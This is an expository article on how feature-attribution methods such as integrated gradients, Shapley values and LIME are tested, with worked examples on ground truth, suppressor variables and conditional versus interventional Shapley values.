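# Evaluating feature-attribution and explanation methods: synthetic single-property tests and real-task evaluation

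## What feature attribution is and how it can be tested

Feature attribution is a family of techniques that explain individual outputs of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes a model and one input, and gives each feature of that input, such as a pixel, a word or a table column, a score that measures how much it contributed to the output. A lender might use the scores to see why a credit model rejected an applicant, and a doctor might use them to find the part of a scan that led to a diagnosis. Demand for these techniques grew in the 2010s with the use of neural networks, which have millions of weights that people can't interpret directly. Researchers have since proposed dozens of attribution methods.

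Feature-attribution methods often produce different scores for the same output, and there are no known correct scores for a trained network to check them against. Researchers therefore test the methods themselves. Some tests use artificial data or hand-built models so that the designers know in advance which features matter. These tests usually isolate one property at a time. Other tests use real data and ordinary trained models, and many score several properties together.

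*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a definition that fits most of the methods in use. Given a model f, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a baseline input x′ that represents the absence of the features, an attribution is a list of numbers (φ₁, …, φₙ), where φᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the output f(x) relative to the baseline. The baseline is needed because attributing an outcome to a feature means comparing that outcome with what would have happened without the feature, and the model still needs some value in the feature's place. A common baseline for images is a black picture, and a common one for text is a vector of zeros in place of each word.

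### Five methods and their formulas

**Gradient times input** multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the output with respect to that feature:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

In a linear model with a zero baseline, the slope is the feature's coefficient, so multiplying it by the feature's value gives exactly what the feature contributes. In a nonlinear model, the slope at one point can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-feature model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the feature scores zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

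**Integrated gradients**, the remedy in the same paper, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calls. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′). This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. In the flat example, the feature now scores 1.

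**Leave-one-out**, or occlusion when the feature is a patch of an image, sets one feature to its baseline value and records the change:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

It needs no access to the model's internals, only the ability to run it.

**Shapley values** come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in a set S keep their real values and the rest sit at the baseline. Then

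φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The weights look forbidding but have a simple reading. Switch the features on one at a time in a random order, note how much the output moves when feature i arrives, and average over all orders. Completeness holds here too. The price is 2ⁿ runs of the model, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. SHAP, a widely used set of tools, mostly approximates these values.

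**Local linear surrogates**, of which LIME is the best known, replace the model near one input with a simpler one. LIME switches random subsets of features off, runs the model on each altered input, and fits a linear model g to the results by minimising

Σ π(z) · [ f(x_z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

Here z is a list of ones and zeros marking which features are on, x_z is the input with only those features on, π(z) gives more weight to versions close to the original, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity in g. The coefficients of g are the attributions.

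A small function shows how much the attributions from these methods can differ. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares integrated gradients with Shapley values on f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)³, using a baseline of (0, 0) and the input (5, 1), where the output is 216. The table adds the other two methods.

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
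| Gradient times input | 540 | 108 | 648 |
| Integrated gradients | 180 | 36 | 216 |
| Leave-one-out | 215 | 91 | 306 |
| Shapley values | 170 | 46 | 216 |

Both slopes at (5, 1) equal 3 · 6² = 108, so gradient times input gives 5 · 108 = 540 and 1 · 108 = 108. Along the path from the baseline, the slope is 3 · (6α)², which averages 36, so integrated gradients gives 5 · 36 = 180 and 1 · 36 = 36. Removing x₁ leaves 1³ = 1 and removing x₂ leaves 5³ = 125, so the leave-one-out scores are 216 − 1 = 215 and 216 − 125 = 91. x₁ adds 125 if it comes first and 215 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 170.

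Expanding the cube explains the differences. It is the sum of 125 from x₁ alone, 1 from x₂ alone, and 90 from two mixed terms, 3x₁²x₂ = 75 and 3x₁x₂² = 15. Leave-one-out counts the whole 90 for both features, so its sum is too high. Shapley values split the 90 evenly. Integrated gradients splits each mixed term in proportion to its exponents, so x₁ receives two thirds of the 75 and one third of the 15. Gradient times input gives values three times as large as integrated gradients, in the same 5:1 ratio. All the values in the table are correct, but the methods differ in how they assign credit for an effect that needs both features.

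LIME has no fixed row in the table because its result depends on the weights π(z). Suppose it fits all four on/off versions of the input with no penalty term. It returns 170 and 46, the Shapley values, if the weights are equal. It returns 215 and 91, the leave-one-out scores, if the version with both features off has zero weight and the other three are weighted.

The scores depend on the baseline as well as the formula. If the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (5, 0), integrated gradients, leave-one-out and Shapley values all give x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 91, because only x₂ now differs from the baseline. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) makes the same point about neural networks, where a feature that is relevant under one baseline can be irrelevant under another.

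One version of the Shapley value defines v(S) as the model's average output over the training rows that match the known features, instead of setting absent features to a baseline value. Sundararajan and Najmi construct a case in which the model computes y² from inputs x and y, and x = 5 occurs in the data only together with y = 5. Knowing that x = 5 therefore determines y, so x receives half the credit, 11.25 out of 22.5, even though it has no effect on the output.

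### The disagreement problem

Explanation methods also disagree about real models. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict diabetes from a standard medical dataset and explained one positive prediction in four ways. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) return to the same patient in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. The patient is 37 years old, with a glucose reading of 154 and a body mass index (BMI) of 31.3. The plain gradient gave the patient's diabetes pedigree function, a score for family history, as the main reason for the prediction. SHAP ranked glucose first and counted BMI as evidence against diabetes. LIME counted glucose and BMI as evidence for diabetes and insulin as evidence against it. Integrated gradients also counted glucose and BMI as evidence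 for diabetes, but counted blood pressure as evidence against it. A doctor who wanted to know whether this patient's weight raised the predicted risk would get opposite answers from SHAP and LIME.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named and measured this disagreement in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. Almost all thought the raw numbers could not be compared across methods, as the table above would suggest. The interviewees counted explanations as disagreeing if the top features, their order or their signs differed.

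Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures such as feature agreement, the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Stricter versions also require matching ranks or signs. They compared six methods on four datasets. For a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants and their risk scores, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negatively correlated rankings on multiple defendants. For a text classifier, most pairs matched in both feature and rank on fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. For images, LIME and a sampling version of SHAP, both working on patches of an image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) had one of 0.001 across individual pixels.

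In a follow-up study, practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

How worrying such a conflict is depends on its cause. Sarpong and Commey argue that two methods with different baselines, or different notions of absence, make different comparisons, so a conflict between them reflects those choices and shows little about the model. The cubed function supports this argument, since we know everything about that model and the scores still differ. But the argument doesn't help the doctor choose between methods, and it doesn't justify every score. In the flat example, gradient times input gave zero to a feature that accounts for the entire output, which is hard to defend as an answer to any question a user is likely to have.

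Agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence that they are correct. Krishna and colleagues found that gradient times input and integrated gradients agreed consistently on the COMPAS dataset, across all the measures and models they used. But the two methods share much of their arithmetic, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation. Deciding between methods requires a standard that doesn't depend on the methods themselves.

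### Faithfulness, plausibility and the deletion test

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that a network may rely on features other than the ones a plausible attribution highlights, and that an odd-looking attribution may accurately reflect a model that works in an odd way.

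A common way of scoring image explanations shows the difference between plausibility and faithfulness. Someone draws a box around the object in a photograph, and the method's score is the share of attribution that falls inside the box. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a picture of a cabbage butterfly for which integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf. The box score counts the leaf pixels as errors. But if the network had learned that such butterflies sit on leaves, a faithful explanation would include those pixels, and a method that ignored them would score higher despite omitting part of what the model uses. The box score measures plausibility, and it measures faithfulness only to the extent that the model relies on the same parts of the image as people do.

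Much of the field has relied on even less evidence. Rawal and colleagues cite a survey of roughly 300 papers proposing new explanation methods, in which one in three offered only anecdotal evidence and one in seven ran a user study. Anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing pictures, can show at most that a method's explanations are plausible.

The deletion test aims at faithfulness and needs no human annotation. In its simplest form it works as follows:

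1. Rank the features of an input by their attribution scores.
2. Set the top feature to a baseline value, run the model again and record the output.
3. Do the same with the next feature, leaving the earlier ones deleted, until none remain.
4. Plot the output against the number of deleted features and compute the area under the curve.

If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly and the area should be small, at least compared with a random order. The insertion test instead adds features to an empty input, and a faithful ranking should make the output rise quickly.

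On the cubed function, deleting x₁ first takes the output from 216 to 1 and then to 0, for an area of 109. Deleting x₂ first takes it from 216 to 125 and then to 0, for an area of 233. Rankings that put x₁ first therefore score better, as they should. But all four methods in the table rank x₁ first, so they all receive 109, even though one credits x₂ with 36 and another with 108. The basic test depends only on the order of the features, not on the sizes of their scores.

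Testing an attribution by altering the input has a more serious weakness on real models. A photograph with a few hundred blackened pixels may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the input is strange, whether or not those pixels mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017. They reported that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish between an artefact of altering the data, a fault in the model and a fault in the attribution method, and they turned to mathematical axioms instead. Other researchers continued to run experiments, but on models whose behaviour they already knew.

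### Synthetic or real, one property or several

Designing a test involves two choices that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the data and model come from an artificial or a natural setting, and the second is how much the test measures. The choices are independent, and examples exist of all four combinations.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests one property at a time, using synthetic data and small hand-built networks that each display a single behaviour. FunnyBirds, a benchmark of computer-drawn birds with removable parts, is also synthetic but scores the same explanations on several qualities. Remove and Retrain (ROAR; Hooker and colleagues, 2019) uses real photographs and measures only faithfulness. It deletes the top-ranked pixels throughout a dataset, trains a new model on what is left and checks whether accuracy falls further than after random deletion. *Explanation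 Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that many popular methods did no better than random on this test. OpenXAI uses models trained on real records, such as loan applications, and gives separate scores for several qualities, including faithfulness and stability.

If a method does well on XAI-Units and badly on OpenXAI, the artificial data may not fully explain the gap, because the two benchmarks differ in both their setting and their range of measurements. A setting can also combine artificial and realistic elements. Commonly, a network is trained in the ordinary way on artificial data, so the designers know the rule that generated the labels but can't be certain that the network learned it.

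"Property" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean a behaviour of the model, such as features that cancel each other. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a system predicts a patient's risk of death. A normal temperature would usually lower the prediction, but not if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. "Property" can also mean a quality of the explanation, such as completeness or stability (whether similar inputs receive similar scores). *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) uses the word this way for the faithfulness, robustness and complexity that existing benchmarks measure.

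The temperature example shows why the meanings need separating. Let x₁ = 1 stand for a normal temperature, x₂ = 1 for a recent dose of the drug, and f = x₁(1 − x₂) for the reduction in predicted risk. With both present, the output is 0, the same as at a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give ½ for the temperature and −½ for the drug, which shows that the two features have opposite effects. Gradient times input and leave-one-out give 0 and −1, so they leave out the effect of the temperature. A method that gave 0 for both features would satisfy completeness, a quality of the explanation, because its scores would add up to the right total. But it would fail a test for cancellation, a behaviour of the model, because it would hide both effects.

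XAI-Units and ROAR are single-property tests in different senses. Each XAI-Units test is built around one model behaviour, and users can score the explanations for more than one quality. ROAR measures one quality of the explanations, and the photo classifiers it runs on may combine any number of unidentified behaviours.

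## What counts as the correct explanation

A benchmark scores an attribution method by comparing the method's output with a ground truth, the answer that the benchmark's designers treat as correct. Designers take this answer from the process that generated the data, the function the model computes, or the measured effect of an intervention. These sources can give different answers for the same prediction, so the same attributions can score well on one benchmark and badly on another.

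Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) give a medical example in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. A disease changes the level of a marker in the body. The marker's normal level also differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. The best model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measurement. Sex should get no credit if the data is the standard, because knowing only a patient's sex doesn't help to predict the disease. But it has a nonzero weight in the model's formula, so it should get credit by that standard, and editing the sex on a patient's record changes the model's output.

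### Three sources of ground truth

Ground truth from the data consists of the features that carry information about the target, the quantity the model learns to predict. Many readers of an explanation want to know which features these are. Wilming and colleagues point out that if an attribution map for a neurological disease highlights a brain region, people will usually discuss that region as a correlate or even a cause of the disease. This kind of ground truth is also practical, because designers who generate their own data know it before they train anything and can reuse it for every model.

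The weakness is that a model may not have learned the rule the designers put into the data. When an explanation doesn't match the expected answer, either the explanation or the model could be at fault. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) calls this the blame problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. In one of his examples, a dataset has several clusters of points, and its designers specify which features matter in each cluster. They declare the horizontal axis irrelevant for one cluster, but a network trained on the data uses that axis to separate the cluster from its neighbour. An attribution that correctly reports this gets a lower score.

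Ground truth from the model's function describes what the model does with its inputs. The argument for it is that the model is what we're trying to explain. An answer taken from the data can penalise a faithful explanation, as the box score could with the butterfly's leaf. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) hold in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* that an explanation should describe how the model produces its prediction, even if the model relies on spurious correlations.

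People can read the function directly only in simple models. Rawal and colleagues note that true explanations are unavailable in real settings, and that researchers commonly use the coefficients of linear models in their place. Akhavan Rahnama prefers simple models as a source of ground truth because they avoid the blame problem. He concedes, however, that a method that explains a logistic regression well may still fail on a neural network.

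Knowing the function also doesn't fully determine the correct scores. It shows which features have any effect, but the cubed function in the previous section had four defensible sets of scores. Even for a linear model, the correct score could be a feature's coefficient, which OpenXAI uses, or the coefficient times the feature's value, which Akhavan Rahnama prefers because the coefficient alone is the same for every input.

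Ground truth from interventions is how the output would change if part of the input were different. Finding it requires only the ability to run the model, so this approach works for networks whose inner workings nobody can interpret, and it measures the trained model itself. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues apply the leave-one-out formula to whole parts of the input, such as a bird's beak. They build on FunnyBirds, where a computer can redraw a bird without its beak. This avoids the strange inputs created by blacking out pixels in a photograph.

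If the ground truth is defined by removing each part of the input and measuring the change in output, a leave-one-out method that removes the same parts in the same way gets a perfect score by construction. The ground truth also shares that method's weaknesses. For example, if either of two parts is enough to produce the output, removing one changes nothing, so both get zero. Designers must also decide what happens to the rest of the input when one part changes. Suppressor variables show that the correct explanation can depend heavily on this decision.

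### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable is a feature unrelated to the target that still improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Sex is a suppressor in the medical example. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use a minimal case:

X₁ = Y − X₂

Suppose X₁ = Y − X₂, where Y is the target and X₂ is independent of Y. The best model is f = X₁ + X₂, which recovers Y exactly. If Y = 1 and X₂ = 3, then X₁ = −2. Both slopes are 1, so gradient times input gives −2 for X₁ and 3 for X₂. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients, leave-one-out and Shapley values give the same scores, and so does LIME if its linear model fits exactly. The methods all give the larger score, and the only positive one, to X₂, which carries no information about Y by itself.

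Haufe and colleagues regard this as a failure, and they state the condition that the methods break. An attribution method has the **statistical association property** (SAP) if every feature to which it gives a significant nonzero score is statistically associated with the target:

feature j gets a nonzero score ⇒ X_j and Y are not independent

They argue that the common purposes of explanation all require the SAP. A doctor who checks a model against medical knowledge will distrust it if the explanation highlights a feature unrelated to the disease, even if the model is using that feature correctly. Without the SAP, a scientist who uses attributions to look for genes involved in a disease will investigate unrelated ones, and someone looking for a way to change an outcome may pick a feature that has no influence on it.

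Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example of how badly such a reading can go. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, and the reading follows

G = 85 + 0.4 · C + 40 · Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, in grams on average 60, and Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes. A large breakfast offers an innocent explanation for a high reading, so for any given reading, more carbohydrate makes diabetes less likely. Shapley values computed from these probabilities accordingly count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. That is sound reasoning about this test result, but someone who read the chart as a list of risk factors would conclude that one big breakfast protects against the disease.

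Most attribution methods lack the SAP. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out the formulas for a two-feature problem in which the noise in the informative feature is correlated with the suppressor. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all gave the suppressor a nonzero score whenever that correlation was nonzero. Looking only at the top-ranked feature doesn't help, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. Pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, was one of the methods that gave the suppressor a score of zero. In the minimal case, the output equals Y, so X₁ gets the variance of Y and X₂ gets zero.

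Common tests of faithfulness don't detect the problem either. Haufe and colleagues note that removing X₂ makes the model's predictions worse, so methods that credit X₂ score better on these tests. In the deletion test from the previous section, with the same numbers, deleting X₂ first takes the output from 1 to −2 and then to 0, for an area of −1.5. Deleting X₁ first takes it from 1 to 3 and then to 0, for an area of 3.5. A smaller area is better, so the ranking with the suppressor, X₂, on top gets the better score.

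Those who want explanations to describe the model can reply that the test is correct, because X₂ affects this model's output. With X₂ at zero, the output would be −2 instead of 1. A developer who saw a score of zero for X₂ and dropped it from the data would ruin the model's predictions. On this view, the score of 3 is accurate, and it is a mistake to read it as a fact about the disease or the gene.

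Haufe and colleagues agree with this reply that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, and that different users need different notions of correctness. But they object that the score doesn't show *how* the model uses a feature. If a hiring model has a nonzero weight on sex, a regulator would want to know whether the model is favouring one sex or removing an irrelevant difference between the sexes from another feature. *Feature salience* (2026) describes the same ambiguity for image classifiers. A watermark may get a high score because the model uses it as a shortcut to the label, or only because the model is cancelling its effect on the rest of the picture, and attribution alone doesn't show which.

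As a standard of correctness, the SAP only rules out false positives, so a method that gave every feature a score of zero would satisfy it. It also fails for features that matter only in combination. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent, each −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let Y = X₁ · X₂. Neither feature is associated with Y by itself, so the SAP requires a score of zero for both, yet together they determine Y. Martin and Haufe use a product of this kind to argue that looking at features one at a time is not enough.

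The paper proposes cc-Shapley, which keeps the combinations but intervenes on the other features instead of passively observing them. In the breakfast example, it gives carbohydrate a score of zero. To use it, users must know which variables cause which, and they often don't.

The SAP is therefore a reasonable requirement for drawing conclusions about individual features in the world, but the wrong one for debugging the model, since a score of zero for X₂ would then be false.

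### Changing the world or editing the input

The two sides also differ about what it means to change X₂. Suppose X₂ rises from 3 to 4 in the world, before anyone takes the measurements. Since X₁ = Y − X₂, X₁ falls from −2 to −3. The model receives −3 and 4, and its output is still 1. Now suppose instead that X₂ stays at 3 in the world, and someone changes only the model's second input to 4. The model receives −2 and 4, and its output rises to 2. Both are interventions on X₂, but only the second changes the output.

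Editing a model's input is different from changing the world. For a loan applicant, the first means a different entry on the form, while the second means a different salary, which may also alter savings and debts. Neither change necessarily affects the target, Y, even if it changes the model's output. If an illness causes a symptom, for example, treating the symptom may lower the predicted risk without curing the illness.

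Benchmarks built on interventions can use either kind of change. Removing a bird's beak and leaving everything else in place is an edit to the input. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, instead let changes spread. Their benchmark tests explanations that score concepts, such as gender or work experience, instead of individual words. They write down a causal model for each of three kinds of text, including job applicants' personal statements. In that model, gender affects education and work experience, and only through them the applicant's quality. To measure the effect of gender on a classifier, they proceed as follows:

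1. Change the applicant's gender and recompute every concept that depends on it.
2. Keep everything else fixed, including the random noise, the writer's persona and the structure of the text.
3. Have a language model write the new statement from the updated concepts.
4. Run the classifier on both statements and record the difference in its output.

CEBaB, an older benchmark, measured effects with restaurant reviews that people had edited to change one concept. On CEBaB, the best explanations came from asking a language model to write the altered text. On LIBERTy, searching existing texts for a similar one with the changed concept worked better. The best search method scored 0.74 for ordering the effects of different changes correctly, where 1 is perfect, and the language model scored 0.49. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models imitate human editing well, which helps only if human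 edits are the ground truth. That is plausible, but the benchmarks also differ in the length and subject of their texts, so the type of intervention may not explain the whole reversal.

LIBERTy also shows how far a model can depart from the data. One of its tasks is to predict whether a nurse will experience violence at work. In the causal model, the true effect of gender on the answer is 1.27 on the paper's scale. Changing gender moved the output of a small Qwen model trained on the data by 1.31, but it moved the output of Llama-3.1, which was not trained on the data, by only 0.23. An explanation that reported a large effect of gender on Llama's predictions would therefore be wrong about the model, even though it would match the data.

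### Conditional and interventional Shapley values

The same dispute arises with the Shapley value, over how to compute v(S). There are two common ways to fill in the unknown features, those outside S.

**Interventional** Shapley values, also called marginal, keep the known features fixed and draw the others from the whole dataset, even if the resulting combination never occurs. The single-baseline version instead takes the other features from one fixed set of replacement values. **Conditional** Shapley values, mentioned in the previous section, average only over cases that match the known features. Interventional and conditional values agree if all features are independent.

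The model f = x₁ does not use x₂, a feature that is an exact copy of x₁ and has a mean of zero.

| Known features | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ only | 0 | x₁ |
| Both | x₁ | x₁ |

The difference is in the third row. If we know x₂ and draw x₁ from the whole dataset, the average output is 0. If we draw x₁ only from cases that match x₂, x₁ must equal x₂, so the output is x₁. Averaging over both orders of adding the features gives interventional values of (x₁, 0) and conditional values of (x₁/2, x₁/2). The copy doesn't have to be exact. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) derives a general formula for linear models with two features of mean 0 and variance 1. For f = x₁ and a correlation of ρ, the unused feature gets a conditional value of ρx₂/2.

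Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a copied feature to argue for interventional values. They distinguish a feature of the real object, such as a person's actual income, from the number someone enters into the algorithm. Features of real objects may influence each other in ways we don't know, but the numbers we enter cause only the output, so we can ask what happens when we set one without affecting the rest. For f = x₁, setting x₂ never changes the output, so the only sensible score for x₂ is zero. Rozenfeld adds that conditional values treat correlation as causation. With two features, they are the average of the scores we would get if x₁ caused x₂ and those we would get if x₂ caused x₁, even if neither causes the other.

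The argument for conditional values is that interventional values rely on inputs that can't exist. If the features include a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence, mixing rows of the dataset will produce ten-year-olds with licences. No such people appear in the training data, so the model's output for them may be meaningless. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland made this argument for risk management, where off-distribution inputs can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores. Rozenfeld considers this a practical problem that better data or better models can at least partly fix, but considers the fault in conditional values fundamental.

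Another argument for conditional values is that they give the same attributions to models that differ only on inputs that never occur. When x₂ is a copy of x₁, the functions x₁, x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂ give the same output for every real case. Their interventional values are (x₁, 0), (0, x₁) and (2x₁, −x₁), while their conditional values are all (x₁/2, x₁/2). If the copy will always be exact, the differences between the models have no consequences, and it is reasonable to ignore them. But if x₁ and x₂ come from two sensors and one may break, the differences matter a great deal, and conditional values hide them.

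*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice depends on the application, and tests one application for each choice.

The first experiment used a logistic regression trained on LendingClub loans to predict default. Each applicant's features were ranked by their Shapley values, and up to ten were then set to the dataset's average, in order of rank, to see how fast the predicted risk fell. The risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

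The second was the search for genes that affect a patient's response to a drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated the drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes affected the response. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they credited genes that the Lasso had dropped.

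The lending result is weaker evidence than it looks. For a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the average, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). Moving the feature to its average lowers the log odds of default by exactly this amount, so no other ranking could have done better. The experiment also edited the model's inputs directly, whereas if an applicant changed their actual circumstances, several features might change together.

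In the gene experiment, interventional values also recovered more of the true genes when Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads weight across correlated genes. They judged this about as effective as using conditional values, but fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours. The poor result on the Lasso was another case of the blame problem, since the interventional values were largely accurate about a model that had dropped relevant genes.

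"True to the data" is also a misleading name for conditional values, because they don't satisfy the SAP. In the suppressor example, let Y and X₂ both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The best estimate of Y given only X₁ = −2 is −1. X₁ therefore contributes −1 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, which averages to a score of 0. X₂ contributes 0 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its score is 1, and it gets all the credit even though it is independent of the target. Conditional values describe the information the features carry about the model's output, given the correlations in the data, and this can differ from the information each feature carries about the target.

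Conditional values can still be useful for detecting proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from health records, without using body mass index (BMI). Interventional values assigned BMI zero credit, while conditional values assigned it some because BMI is correlated with features that the model did use. If the missing feature were race, an auditor would want to know that the model used features correlated with it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis could also reveal the connection.

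The dispute continues. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent versions of TreeSHAP, a widely used tool for models built from decision trees, use interventional values by default, and develops conditional values as the alternative. People who use Shapley values without choosing between the two kinds may therefore get an answer about the model when they wanted one about the data.

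### How the choice affects benchmark scores

The benchmark by Wilming and colleagues takes its ground truth from the data. They generated 8 by 8 pixel images in two classes. The class determined a signal in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right corners. A good classifier can use the upper right corner to cancel the distractor in the upper left, so the upper right pixels are suppressors. The benchmark counts any importance an explanation assigns to them as an error.

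When the signal was strongest, the linear classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. Pattern and three related methods came close to a perfect score at separating signal pixels from the rest. LIME stayed around 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. SHAP did only moderately well, even with an option that accounts for correlations. Some methods assigned more importance to the upper right corner, which contains no signal, than to the lower left, which contains only signal and noise.

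If the benchmark had used the classifier's weights as its ground truth, the ranking would have been very different. Reading off the weights would have scored perfectly by definition, and Pattern would have lost points for leaving the upper right corner blank. The results are good evidence that LIME and SHAP are unreliable for finding informative pixels, but not that they misreport what the classifier does.

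The source of the ground truth also affects what a low score can mean. If the ground truth comes from the data, a low score may be due to the model rather than the explanation method. Wilming and colleagues partly allow for this with a second measure that uses only the highest-scoring pixels, so a method isn't penalised for leaving out signal pixels that the classifier may not use. If the ground truth comes from the model's function, the model can't be the cause of a low score, but the score may depend on a convention, such as whether the correct attributions are coefficients or coefficients times values. If it comes from interventions, a low score may mean only that the method and the benchmark remove features in different ways.

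The two examples in this section can serve as a small benchmark. Each ground truth below marks the features that should receive credit, assuming in the second example that the target is x₁ itself.

| Ground truth | Model X₁ + X₂, where X₂ is a suppressor | Model x₁, where x₂ is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Association with the target | X₁ only | Both |
| Model's function | Both | x₁ only |
| Editing one input | Both | x₁ only |
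| Changing one feature in the world | X₁ only | x₁, and also x₂ if x₂ causes x₁ |

Pattern credits only x₁ in the suppressor case. In the copy case it credits both features, because the copy has the same covariance with the output as the original. Interventional Shapley values credit both features in the suppressor case and only x₁ in the copy case. Conditional Shapley values credit both features in both cases, at least for most inputs. If the ground truth is association with the target, Pattern is correct in both cases, conditional values only in the copy case, and interventional values in neither. If the ground truth is which features the model's function depends on, interventional values are correct in both cases, conditional values only in the suppressor case, and Pattern in neither.

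## Redundancy: when several features would each be enough

Suppose a spam filter blocks any message that contains "free money" or "act now", and a message contains both. If you delete only one phrase, the message is still blocked, so neither phrase seems to matter, even though together they are the only reason for the block. Redundancy means that several features or components could each support the same output. It makes attributions hard to score even when everyone knows the model's function and agrees to derive the ground truth from it.

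### OR and AND

The spam filter computes OR, which is 1 if at least one input is 1. A filter that blocked only messages with both phrases would compute AND, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Gradient-based methods need smooth versions of these functions, such as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ for OR and x₁x₂ for AND. These two smooth functions and the plain average, ½x₁ + ½x₂, all equal 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

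| Method | OR | AND | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (½, ½) |
| Leave-one-out | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (½, ½) |
| Integrated gradients | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Shapley values | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

Leave-one-out gives each input 0 for OR, because removing one input leaves the output at 1, and gives each input 1 for AND, because removing one takes the output to 0. Shapley values, integrated gradients and LIME with equal weights all give each input ½ for both functions. For Shapley values, the first input added to OR contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, and the order is reversed for AND, so each input averages ½. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path from the baseline to the input. The slope with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂ for OR, which falls from 1 to 0, and x₂ for AND, which rises from 0 to 1, so both average ½. LIME's linear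 models for the two functions differ only in the intercept (¼ for OR and −¼ for AND), which isn't part of the attribution.

The zeros for OR correctly give the effect of deleting one phrase, and the halves fairly divide the total. But a benchmark that takes one of these answers as the truth will give the other method a low score. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues get the ground truth for their redrawn birds by removing one part at a time, and by that standard Shapley values would be wrong on both OR and AND. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021), which applies these methods to investment returns, instead treats leave-one-out as deficient because it allocates nothing to either feature in a two-feature example.

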